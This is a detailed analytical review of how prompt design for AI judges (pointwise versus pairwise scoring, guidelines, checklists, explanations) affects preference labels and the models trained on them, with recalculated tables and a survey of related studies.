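The team repeated the comparison twice, once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and once with requests from UltraFeedback in place of ShareGPT. Three of the averages they give for these replications do not match the benchmark scores beside them, and He and colleagues have the same figures in both the PDF and the web version. With Qwen as the judge, the protocol with guidelines and explanation averages 41.04, not 40.04. On the UltraFeedback requests, the bare pairwise protocol averages 41.34 instead of 41.70, and the guided one 41.35 instead of 41.19. (This assumes that the mistakes are in the averages and not in the benchmark scores. The first one looks like a single mistyped digit.)

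The table below has the recalculated averages.

| Judge's prompt | Main experiment | Qwen as judge | UltraFeedback requests | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, bare | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 | 43.18 |
| Two answers, bare | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 | 41.36 |
| Two answers, guidelines | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35 | 41.48 |
| Two answers, explanation | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 | 41.46 |
| Two answers, guidelines and explanation | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 | 41.40 |
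| Two answers, checklist and explanation | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 | 40.55 |

With the corrected figures, the checklist came last in all three experiments and the bare pointwise prompt came first. In the printed figures, the checklist was only second worst with Qwen as the judge.

Across three experiments with five benchmarks each, pointwise labels produced the best model in 13 of 15 comparisons, tied for best in one, and came second in the other. Their lead also holds on LiveBench, which does not use an AI judge. There, the models trained on pointwise labels beat the starting model every time, while 13 of the 15 models trained on pairwise labels scored below it. The pairwise labels seem to have made the models somewhat worse at getting right answers, as well as somewhat less appealing to a GPT judge.

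The replications change the judge and the requests but keep the same starting model, training method and benchmarks. Both judges are open models from 2024, so it is unclear whether the much stronger judges of late 2026 would show the same pattern.

### Guidelines and explanations made no consistent difference

Four of the six protocols form a small factorial experiment. All four show the judge two answers, and they cover every combination of guidelines or none with an explanation or none. These are the means over the three experiments:

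| | No guidelines | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.36 | 41.48 |
| Explanation | 41.46 | 41.40 |

The two protocols with guidelines averaged 0.03 points higher than the two without, and the two with explanations averaged 0.01 points higher than the two without. The bare pairwise prompt, which had neither, was marginally the worst of the four, but it should have been the best if either addition had made the labels appreciably noisier.

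The averages are near zero, but the individual results vary in both directions. The effect of guidelines was −0.35 in the main experiment, −0.17 with Qwen as the judge and +0.60 on the UltraFeedback requests. Adding guidelines to a prompt that already asked for an explanation lowered the score by 0.86 points with Qwen and raised it by 1.19 on UltraFeedback. The simplest explanation is that the scores vary by about this much anyway, though Qwen may handle guidelines and explanations together badly, or UltraFeedback's requests may need a scale.

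A bigger gap in the design is that He and colleagues tested only five of the eight combinations of one or two answers, with or without guidelines, and with or without an explanation. The three they left out are all pointwise, as is their best protocol. That protocol therefore has no version with guidelines or an explanation to compare it with, so the data can't show whether adding a page of guidelines would have raised or lowered its score.

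### How much could be chance?

He and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so their tables have no error bars. Other work suggests how large they should be. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) repeated each DPO run with three random seeds, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Seeds can matter more than that. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project whose researchers had compared single training runs until they varied only the seed and found a spread roughly twice the error bar usually quoted for a benchmark score.

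AI-judged benchmarks add another source of error, because the judge may give different verdicts on the same answers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers from two models to 500 Arena-Hard requests three times, with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but on average the verdicts on 21.2% of the requests changed between a win, a loss and a tie from one run to the next. Changing the judge's instructions moved the overall score by up to 4.1 points. Yorke used a newer version of Arena-Hard and deliberately chose two closely matched models, so these figures don't apply directly here. Still, the four pairwise protocols in the main experiment differ by only 0.9 points on Arena-Hard, which is too little to draw any conclusion from.

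MT-Bench is a concern for the same reason. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) reports that a model often gets different scores on the same MT-Bench item. The benchmark has 80 conversations and accounts for almost half of the pointwise prompt's lead over the bare pairwise prompt in the main experiment. In the replications it accounts for very little, and most of the lead comes from LiveBench, WildBench and Arena-Hard.

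The four pairwise protocols also give a rough estimate of how much results vary by chance. If guidelines and explanations have no effect, the four protocols are repeats of one experiment, and the differences between them come from everything else that varies, including the training run and the benchmark judges. The standard deviation of their averages, pooled over the three experiments, is about 0.4 points.

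The pointwise result looks solid against that scatter. The bare pointwise prompt beat the mean of the four pairwise protocols by 2.0, 1.9 and 1.3 points, and the average lead of 1.76 is about seven times its standard error of 0.25. The checklist fell short of the same mean by 1.1, 0.7 and 0.8 points, an average of 0.87, or about three and a half standard errors. The checklist result is decent evidence, but it depends on a guess that checklist-trained models scatter as much as the others.

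By the same estimate, the study could easily have missed an effect of guidelines or explanations of up to half a point in either direction. For comparison, all of the preference training together added 6 to 9 points.

### What was wrong with the checklist?

The checklist protocol differs from the protocols most similar to it in several ways. Its prompt has no score bands, so the closest comparison is with the protocol that asks only for an explanation. The checklist scored 1.4 points lower than that protocol in the main experiment, 1.1 lower with Qwen and 0.2 lower on UltraFeedback. The two protocols still differ in the checklist's questions and its rule that more yeses should mean a higher score.

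The small model that wrote the questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was given the request and the earlier conversation but not the two answers, so its questions couldn't be based on how the answers differed. In one example printed by He and colleagues, the request was to summarise a marketing method in bullet points for an agency. Three of the model's five questions overlap heavily. They ask whether the answer clearly summarises the main ideas, accurately conveys the key takeaways, and covers all the essential aspects. The other two ask whether the bullet points suit the agency and whether they are concise and easy to understand.

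The counting rule can also distort the scores. An answer that invents a step of the method but is otherwise clear, complete, concise and well suited to the agency gets four yeses out of five, while an accurate answer that leaves out part of the method and isn't suited to the agency gets three. A judge asked only for overall quality could treat the invented step as disqualifying, but a judge that counts yeses has to treat it the same as any other fault. The judge followed the rule to some extent, since answers with a higher share of yeses got higher scores on both sets of requests.

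If this is what happened, the checklist caused a criterion shift and not label noise, and the benchmark columns give some support to that reading. Compared with the protocol that had guidelines and an explanation, the checklist lowered the three AI-judged scores by an average of 1.9 points. It raised the two program-checked ones by an average of 0.7, and on LiveBench its models did better in all three experiments. Random errors in the labels should have weakened everything the model learned. A loss in general appeal together with a small gain in getting things right looks more like labels that rewarded something different. (The gain is small enough to be chance, so this is a hint and no more.)

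The results don't clearly show that checklists in general are the problem. WildBench's judge also uses checklists, written for each task, yet the checklist-trained model came last on that benchmark every time. If the checklist labels had captured what WildBench's checklists reward, the model should have done well there. The problem may be the quality of the questions or the counting, and the experiment can't separate the two because it tested only one kind of checklist.

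### Better labels, or better pairs?

All six protocols used the same requests and produced the same number of pairs, but the pairs themselves differed. A judge's scores determine which of two answers counts as better and also which answers are paired at all, since a tie has no winner to train on.

A protocol can therefore change the training data without changing which of any two answers is preferred. Suppose four answers score 9, 7, 6 and 5 under one prompt, and 9, 5, 3 and 0 under another. Both prompts rank the answers in the same order, so the labels are identical. But only one of the six possible pairs has a gap of 4 or more under the first prompt, compared with four under the second.

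Gaps matter a great deal in this training setup, as He and colleagues themselves showed. When they labelled all the pairs with the bare pointwise prompt, pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 produced better models than pairs with a gap of 1 (by 1.3 points) or of 4 or more (by 5.4). In another test, they held the mix of gaps steady and varied the preferred answer's score. Pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 did 9.4 points better than pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or lower.

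The source of the preferred answer also mattered. When the starting model's own answers were always the rejected ones, training lowered the model's average score on three benchmarks from 16.9 to 15.9. A balanced mix raised it to 29.4.

In a final experiment with 14,000 pairs, the team gained 1.78 points by switching from pairwise to pointwise labels. Keeping the pointwise labels and choosing the pairs more carefully, by gap, score and author, added another 2.46. These effects are as large as any in the protocol comparison, so the protocols' training results could differ by two or three points even if their labels were equally accurate. A chart in the study's appendix shows high consistency between the labels from the different strategies. This makes that explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it, because a small share of changed labels can also do damage if the errors cluster.

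The ambiguity affects every row of the tables, including the null results for guidelines and explanations, where slightly worse pairs might have offset slightly better labels.

### A single score beat an average of five

He and colleagues also compared three ways of turning the pointwise judge's output into a score: the most likely score from a single run (greedy decoding), the average of five runs, and the probability-weighted score. Greedy decoding gave the best model, 1.9 points ahead of averaging and 1.4 ahead of weighting.

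The researchers suggested that greedy decoding is consistent and so avoids the noise of random sampling. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and probability weighting also did worse than greedy decoding, even though it involves no random sampling. The researchers suggested that "tokenization artifacts", side effects of how the model splits text into units, could explain that result, but they didn't test for them.

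Pair selection is another possible explanation. Greedy scores are whole numbers, and gaps of 0 and 1 were the most common in the data, so many close pairs are ties and are dropped. Averaging and weighting break those ties with gaps of a few tenths, so the close pairs can enter the training data. The team's results show that pairs with small gaps are less useful than pairs with moderate ones. If that is the reason, finer scores may have been more accurate and still have produced a worse training set. The replications did not include this comparison, so the differences of 1.4 and 1.9 points also come from a single experiment.

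### The reward model with the better test score trained the worse model

In the remaining comparison, the team replaced the judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a reward model that outputs only a number. At the time, Skywork led RewardBench with a score of 94.3, while Llama was 40th with 84.0. Yet the model trained on Llama's labels scored higher on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average.

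He and colleagues concluded that RewardBench may undervalue judges that write their scores as text. But the two scorers also differ in other ways. One is a 27-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family, and the other is a 70-billion-parameter model from the same Llama family as the model in training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe training this series of reward models on about 80,000 pairs. Nearly three quarters of the pairs came from synthetic datasets that another reward model had labelled, and half of those were mathematics problems, which are very different from ShareGPT's conversations.

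Such differences can have large effects. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 17 reward models to train the same starting model as He's team, but with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model from the one being trained, or when it had learned only from Skywork's data but had to score other kinds of requests. Several of the reward models with the highest test scores barely improved the trained model.

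The family mismatch may not explain the Skywork result. In DPO, the scorer only ranks answers that already exist. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models in a similar way, to pick the best of 16 finished answers, the models' test scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

A scorer that was right more often on a standard test trained a worse model, and whatever the cause, this is a problem for the study's main argument. *R-Align* (2026) similarly reports that the accuracy of judges that write out their reasons only weakly predicted how well the models they trained would perform. So a protocol that trains a better model does not necessarily produce more accurate labels.

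### From benchmark scores to people's preferences

The authors' conclusion relies heavily on the phrase "real-world preference signals", but they did not compare the labels from any of the six prompts with human labels. WildBench and Arena-Hard use requests from real people, but GPT-4o and an early version of GPT-4 judge the answers.

Those AI-judged scores also account for most of the average gain. With the bare pointwise labels, Arena-Hard rose by 20 points, WildBench by 14 and MT-Bench by 8 (on the 100-point scale), while Eurus and LiveBench rose by 2 to 3 each. A protocol can therefore do well in the table if its labels favor responses that GPT-4 rates highly, whether or not people would rate them highly too.

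The benchmark judges also follow elaborate protocols. WildBench's judge gets a checklist and has to justify its scores in writing. Under the standard instructions in the newer version of Arena-Hard, as Yorke describes them, the judge writes its own answer first and then considers helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors and missing information. If instructions like these made a judge a poor guide to what people prefer, the WildBench and Arena-Hard scores would be poor evidence about the six prompts. LiveBench avoids this problem, and its results support the pointwise prompt. But it measures whether answers are correct, and people's votes often depend on other things.

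The study gives a developer with a similar setup good reason to score answers one at a time and to distrust checklists from a small model. It did not directly test the claim that simpler prompts follow human preference more closely. Comparing the six sets of labels with people's votes on the same answers would have done so, without training any models.

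## Do longer instructions and rubrics bring AI labels closer to human ones?

In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared preference labels from an AI judge, PaLM 2, with human ones. They counted how often the two matched under different prompts, using 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs for each of three tasks: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful replies and harmless replies.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
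|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Bare, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Bare, explanation | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Detailed, explanation | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, explanation, two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

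Detailed instructions raised agreement by 1.3 points on summaries and 0.7 on harmlessness, and lowered it by 0.2 on helpfulness. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance. If two prompts lead to opposite verdicts on a tenth of 3,500 pairs, the gap between their agreement rates has a standard error of about half a point.

Asking for an explanation added 1.2 to 1.4 points with the bare prompt but at most 0.6 with the detailed one. The request for an explanation and the detailed instructions may partly overlap, since for summaries the request already listed the four qualities that the instructions describe.

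Adding worked examples to the prompt improved agreement on harmlessness and slightly reduced it on the other two tasks, but with eight examples, agreement on summaries fell by 7.6 points. That drop is much too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. The prompts all fit within the model's context window. To check whether they had chosen bad examples, the team tried ten random ones, one at a time, and the best only matched the bare prompt. They didn't repeat that check with eight examples in the prompt.

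There was also little room for improvement on summaries. By an earlier estimate, people agree with one another on these summaries 73–77% of the time, and the judge's best prompt reached 78%. (The comparison flatters the judge a little, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs where the human labeller was confident.)

### Newer judges

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested three prompt lengths on ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The shortest prompt had a minimal instruction, while the longest had scoring rules, a step-by-step procedure and a larger set of examples. The models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and marked responses to difficult exam questions as right or wrong using the correct answers provided.

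Prompt length made almost no difference to agreement with human ratings of sentiment, which was 0.963 to 0.964 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On toxicity, agreement rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest. Much of that gain came from one scale, from −3 to 3, on which the judges rated toxicity too high unless the prompt explained what the numbers meant.

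The judges' accuracy on the exam answers averaged 96.5%, and changing the prompt length moved it by only 0.4 points on average. The mix of errors changed more, with wrong acceptances falling from 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. A typical judge made only about 21 errors on the 600 answers, so wrong acceptances fell from roughly 17 to 11.

So the accuracy of current judges seems robust to long prompts, at least on easy judgments. However, Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2024 study by Thakur and colleagues in which complex or lengthy prompts reduced accuracy. Their own result also may not apply to preference labels, because neither of their tasks involved choosing the better of two answers. And for most of the exam answers, they treated the judges' majority verdict as correct, which makes all the judges look accurate.

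### One checklist, two ways to ask

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) changed the rubric given to two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, but kept the human scores the same. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of item pairs that judge and human rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0 means the judge does no better than chance.

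They first tested student essays, scored on criteria such as organisation and word choice. Their edited rubric included three sample essays and extra context, and the judge scored each criterion in a separate call. With GPT-4o, the edited rubric beat both unedited versions on all 13 combinations of essay question and criterion. The largest gain was for word choice on one question, where τ rose from 0.439 to 0.554. Llama's results were less consistent. On that question, adding examples and context to the separate calls significantly lowered its agreement on three of five criteria.

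Huynh and colleagues also concluded that complex rubrics tend to reduce agreement with human raters. GPT-4o's τ was 0.437 on an essay question whose overall rubric had many interlocking sub-criteria, compared with 0.695 and 0.629 on the two questions with simpler rubrics. This is weak evidence, because the essays and the human raters also differed between questions.

The more striking result came from 250 language-model answers to 50 instructions. Three experts had given each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and separately answered a checklist of yes/no questions about it.

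| How the judge scored | Human reference | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | Overall scores | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| One overall score, three examples | Overall scores | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Checklist, all questions in one call | Checklist answers | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Checklist, one call per question | Checklist answers | 0.464 | 0.445 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.536 means that GPT-4o ordered about 77% of pairs as the experts did. The figure is 58% for the checklist in one call, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and 73% for separate calls.

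The human reference changes halfway down the table, so the results for overall scores and checklists aren't directly comparable. The experts' overall scores and checklist answers had a τ of only about 0.53 with each other, so even careful people rank answers quite differently when they count yeses. The fair comparison is between the two checklist versions, which used the same questions and the same reference. Putting all the questions in one call removed most of the agreement with that reference.

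### Judges that agree with one another

When judges disagree about an answer, the rubric may be ambiguous, and clarifying it might improve the labels. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with 129,770 requests to five AI judges, ranging from the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to Claude Opus 5.5. They fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance in their own protocol, but did not register it externally.

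They split each rubric into clauses and measured, on a small development set, how often the judges disagreed about each one. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most disputed clauses, adding examples where suitable ones existed. As a control, it followed the same instructions to rewrite an equal number of clauses picked at random from the rest. The other four conditions were the original guideline, the same guideline split into a list, a single rewrite of the whole text, and a published judging prompt.

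| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR (chat replies) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

These figures are changes from the original guideline to the version with the disputed clauses rewritten. Only the +0.069 met the criteria Han and Kim had set for an effect. The 95% interval for the change in agreement with people on SummEval runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a large undetected gain there is unlikely.

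Rewriting random clauses barely changed agreement among the judges, so choosing the disputed ones did matter for consensus. But in all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more after the random rewrites than after the targeted ones, by margins that could be chance. Han and Kim's explanation is that an editor who clarifies an ambiguous clause has to pick one reading of it. Without human labels, the editor can't know which reading the human annotators had in mind, and may commit all five judges to the wrong one.

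Han and Kim also measured label noise directly, by having each judge score some items three times. With the clarified rubric, the share of repeated scores that differed on the news summaries fell from 24.6% to 21.4% for GPT-6 Luna and from 10.2% to 5.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It rose from 8.6% to 11.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 6.2% to 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The same edits made some judges more consistent and others less consistent, so guidelines do not always reduce noise or always add it.

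*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly reports that detailed instructions made judges more consistent across rewordings of the prompt but barely improved their ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

Neither set of results shows how a bare prompt would have performed in Han and Kim's experiment, because even the original condition used the benchmark's full annotation guideline. Their closest test of elaborate prompts used HealthBench's official grading template, which scored 0.619 on their measure of agreement with physicians, compared with 0.681 for the guideline.

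### Sentence by sentence or all at once

More detailed instructions can raise agreement on one quality and lower it on another. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians judge 300 answers to real patients' questions. The physicians rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, with a detailed codebook for each method. Rating by sentence raised their agreement on correctness from 0.74 to 0.90 but lowered it on relevance from 0.71 to 0.32. Relevance depends on how the sentences in an answer work together, whereas a factual error is usually confined to one sentence.

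GPT-4o, given nearly the same codebooks, followed this pattern when it rated on a three-point scale. Sentence-level instructions brought it closer to the physicians on correctness and on whether the answer communicated risks, but further from them on relevance. Bologna and colleagues then combined the sentence ratings into a single pass or fail, so that one incorrect sentence failed the whole answer for correctness and one relevant sentence was enough to pass it for relevance. Agreement fell on all three qualities, even though the sentence ratings were unchanged.

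### How a checklist can pick the wrong answer

Suppose a user writes, "My flight leaves at 00:30 on Friday. When should I set off for the airport?" Answer A is "Thursday evening, at about 9. The flight leaves just after midnight, so Friday evening is too late." Answer B is "Friday evening, at about 9. Allow extra time for traffic, check in online and keep your passport handy." Almost anyone would prefer A, because a user who followed B would miss the flight.

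A small model that sees only the request might write these questions:

| Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give a day and time? | yes | yes |
| Is it clear and easy to follow? | yes | yes |
| Does it allow for traffic or delays? | no | yes |
| Does it mention check-in or documents? | no | yes |

Answer B wins by four to two. Each question is reasonable, and the judge has answered each one correctly. If we add a fifth question, "Is the day correct?", A still loses by four to three. A wins only if that question counts for more than two points.

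The same thing can be written as a weighted sum. For each quality $k$, let $d_k$ be 1 if only answer A has it, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if there is no difference. The preference for A is then

$$\sum_k w_k d_k$$

where $w_k$ is how much quality $k$ matters. A bare prompt leaves all the weights to the judge. A checklist with a counting rule sets the weight of everything on the list to 1 and of everything else to 0. If those weights are wrong, the result is a criterion shift.

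### Criteria that leave out what people care about

The first version of the flight checklist had no question about the day. Omissions like this are common when a model writes the criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human ones for the same requests. The best method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, even though it started from general criteria that people had written.

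In one of its cases, a request couldn't be fulfilled. The human rubric required the answer to admit this, and the human verdict was to reject an answer that misleadingly appeared complete. The model-written rubric had become a list of implementation details, such as whether the answer used particular software libraries, and the judge using it accepted the answer.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes a test on 1,147 difficult pairs in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised accuracy by 27% on average. The model-written rubrics tended to focus on surface features such as format and length, and giving the models more computing time did not close the gap. The survey warns that a rubric focused on such features may be worse than none.

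In *RubricRAG* (2026), rubrics that people had written for the specific request helped judges more than general rubrics or no rubric. Models sometimes consider the criteria that their own rubrics leave out. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) distinguishes requirements that a model never came up with from those it listed as candidates and then dropped from the final rubric.

This is the best documented way that a rubric can make labels worse, although the clearest examples are pairs that researchers chose for their difficulty. It is also consistent with the poor result of the model-written checklists in He and colleagues' experiment.

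### Equal weights for unequal criteria

A complete list of criteria can still fail if it gives a serious error, such as a missed flight, the same weight as a minor one, such as a missing travel tip. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how much weights matter, using 50,013 pairs of answers and 21 AI judges. Each judge chose the better answer overall and, in separate calls, compared the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail.

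Judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. When two judges both gave clear verdicts on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time. The natural explanation is that they weighed the same observations differently, though some of these splits may come from the other attributes, of which there were up to 67. Some of the most important attributes are also the most disputed. Judges who chose different winners agreed on which response's final answer was more correct only 66.0% of the time.

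The right weights depend on whose labels the developer wants to match. The preferred answer tended to be more verbose in one of the datasets and less verbose in another, so no fixed checklist that gives a point for detail could suit both.

Cao and colleagues then estimated the weights from labels. They left each judge's attribute comparisons alone, fitted new weights for each dataset, and predicted which answer the dataset's own label favoured on pairs they had held back. Average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. (The labels were a mixture of human preferences, AI preferences and benchmark answers.)

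They also tested a rubric on four judges. They listed the six attributes with the largest fitted weights as criteria in the prompt and let the judge decide how to combine them. In a second version, they used fitted weights to combine the judge's comparisons on the same six attributes.

| Judge | No rubric | Six criteria in the prompt | Same six, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
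| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

All four judges did better with the rubric than without it, which is evidence against a general rule that criteria make labels worse. But these criteria were chosen by studying thousands of labels, not generated by a small model from the request. Weighting the criteria properly improved three of the four judges by a further 1.8 to 2.8 points.

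There is good evidence that weights matter, but the evidence that equal weights do damage is more indirect, because Cao and colleagues never had a judge count yes answers. Huynh and colleagues did, and suspected that equal weighting explained part of their poor checklist results, but they didn't test other weights.

### Early verdicts that spill over

A teacher who dislikes an essay's opening may also mark down its spelling. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It could also affect an AI judge that works through a whole rubric in one response, because the judge produces each verdict from text that includes its earlier ones.

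Some of GPT-4o's essay scores fit this pattern. On two of Huynh and colleagues' three essay questions, its scores on the first criterion matched human scores better when it scored all the criteria in one call (0.696 against 0.673, and 0.652 against 0.610), while the third and fourth criteria matched better in separate calls. On the remaining question, however, the last criterion matched better in a single call. Llama's scores matched human ones less well in a single call on nearly every criterion, wherever the criterion came in the list.

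*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in twelve AI essay judges as the correlation that remained between their scores on different criteria after accounting for the essay's real quality. This correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Human raters with a strong halo also scored 0.26, so AI judges are not clearly worse than people. The human raters' values also changed considerably depending on whether the calculation included the AI judges, so the measure is unstable.

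The standard precaution against the halo effect is to score each criterion in a separate call, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method. Separate calls clearly helped in the experiments by Huynh and colleagues, but they also make each prompt simpler, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from removing the halo effect.

### A drift towards "yes"

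Huynh and colleagues looked at why the single-call checklist had done so badly and found that the judges' probabilities leaned heavily towards "yes". With separate calls, the mix of answers was closer to the mix in human answers.

A judge that says yes too often can ruin a ranking even if it favours neither answer. If one answer meets three of five criteria and another meets four, a judge that says yes to everything gives both full marks. The label then depends on tiny differences in probability or on a coin flip. The resulting errors look much like label noise, unlike those from a wrong weight.

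This drift towards "yes" is probably not general among AI judges. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three newer judges, including GPT-5-Thinking, were stricter than human experts about whether a research plan satisfied a rubric item. The longest prompts in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test made judges less likely to accept answers. A developer should check for the drift by comparing the AI judge's share of yeses with the human share.

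### Wording that the judge can misread

Under one HealthBench criterion, an answer passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim tested this criterion on an invented answer made up entirely of such questions. Two of their five judges passed the answer. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly wrote that the answer asked follow-up questions and should therefore fail, but then output "true" for whether it met the criterion, apparently because the behavior the criterion describes had occurred.

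Mistakes like this are dangerous because they can be systematic. A judge that inverts one criterion across a whole dataset rewards the behaviour the developer wanted to discourage.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a broader problem of the same kind. When they reversed a criterion or the relevant part of the answer, judges often failed to change their verdicts. Simple classifiers trained only on the text of the rubrics could also partly predict the judges' decisions. Some of this predictability is expected, since most answers will meet an easy criterion and few will meet a hard one. But that doesn't explain why judges failed to respond to a reversed criterion, which suggests that they sometimes go by a general impression, whatever the rubric says.

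These results show that misreadings occur, but not how often they flip a preference label. Misreadings are the easiest fault to fix. A developer can phrase each criterion so that "yes" always counts in the answer's favour, and test it on an obviously good answer and an obviously bad one before labelling starts.

### Too many instructions at once

The most popular explanation, that a long prompt overloads the judge, has the weakest evidence. Three results support it: the drop with eight examples in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the lower agreement on the intricate essay rubric, and the collapse of the single-call checklist. All three come from models of 2023 and 2024 and have other possible causes.

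A clean test of overload would keep the content the same and change only how much of it the judge handles at once. Han and Kim came close when they split the original guideline into a list of sub-criteria without otherwise changing it. Agreement with people fell from 0.501 to 0.480 on news summaries, which could be chance, and stayed the same on the other two datasets. This result and the steady accuracy that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found suggest that overload is a minor problem for current judges with prompts of ordinary length.

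### Which checklist questions help?

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found checklists more useful than He and colleagues did. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, and eight judges used them to compare 885 pairs of answers. Six of the eight judges were least accurate without a checklist, even though they had to give reasons first when they didn't have one.

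Two differences help explain the contrast. GPT-4o writes much better checklists than the small model He and colleagues used. The pairs also came from LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark on which human annotators agree more than 90% of the time. A checklist of requirements is better suited to judging instruction-following than to judging matters of taste.

Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only where it seemed necessary. They ran each judge ten times without one, then added the checklist for pairs on which the ten verdicts conflicted. This significantly improved accuracy in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. When the judges scored single answers from 1 to 5 instead of comparing pairs, none of the 48 combinations improved significantly.

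Finally, the researchers removed checklist questions one at a time to see how each affected the scores given by a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B. In checklists that had moved its scores away from the human ones, about 40% of the questions were harmful, meaning that removing any one of them brought the scores closer, though the effect was usually small. The researchers read a sample of the harmful questions and judged over 85% of them sound. Most of the sound ones matched criteria that people had written themselves. The helpful questions were mostly about something the request had explicitly asked for.

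## Does asking the judge to explain itself make its labels worse?

Asking a judge for an explanation makes it write some text before its verdict but, unlike guidelines or a checklist, doesn't tell it what to value. Whether the explanation helps seems to depend on the kind of verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that explanations usually made AI judges less accurate when they scored answers, but usually more accurate when they picked the better of two.

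### Worse scores, better rankings

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a specialist judge. They used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which all human voters agreed. A judge got one point for the right winner and half a point for a tie.

Each prompt had two versions. Both listed the same qualities for the judge to consider, such as accuracy, depth and creativity, and one also required a short explanation before the verdict. The table gives each judge's accuracy on RewardBench with an explanation, then without one.

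| Judge | Scores one answer | Scores two answers | Names the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% → 88.0% | 87.1% → 87.6% | 88.6% → 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% → 79.3% | 72.1% → 76.8% | 74.2% → 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% → 72.1% | 68.1% → 71.0% | 63.9% → 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% → 75.2% | 70.5% → 70.8% | 69.7% → 48.8% |

These figures use the mean of the judgment distribution, which weights each possible score or verdict by its probability. Four judges, two scoring formats and five test sets (the four parts of RewardBench, plus MT-Bench) gave 40 scoring comparisons, and the judge did better without an explanation in 30 of them. Llama and Prometheus each did better without one in nine of their ten comparisons. GPT-4o did better without one in six of its ten, and its overall accuracy changed by only about half a point in either scoring format. So explanations mostly hurt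 the small judges' scores.

When the judges had to name a winner, the three small ones did 5 to 21 points worse without an explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small model has trouble comparing two long answers in one step, and that writing an explanation lets it make the comparison in stages. Scoring both answers already provides an intermediate step, because the judge writes the first score before it chooses the second. Lee and colleagues' finding of small gains from explanations fits this account, since their judge also named a winner.

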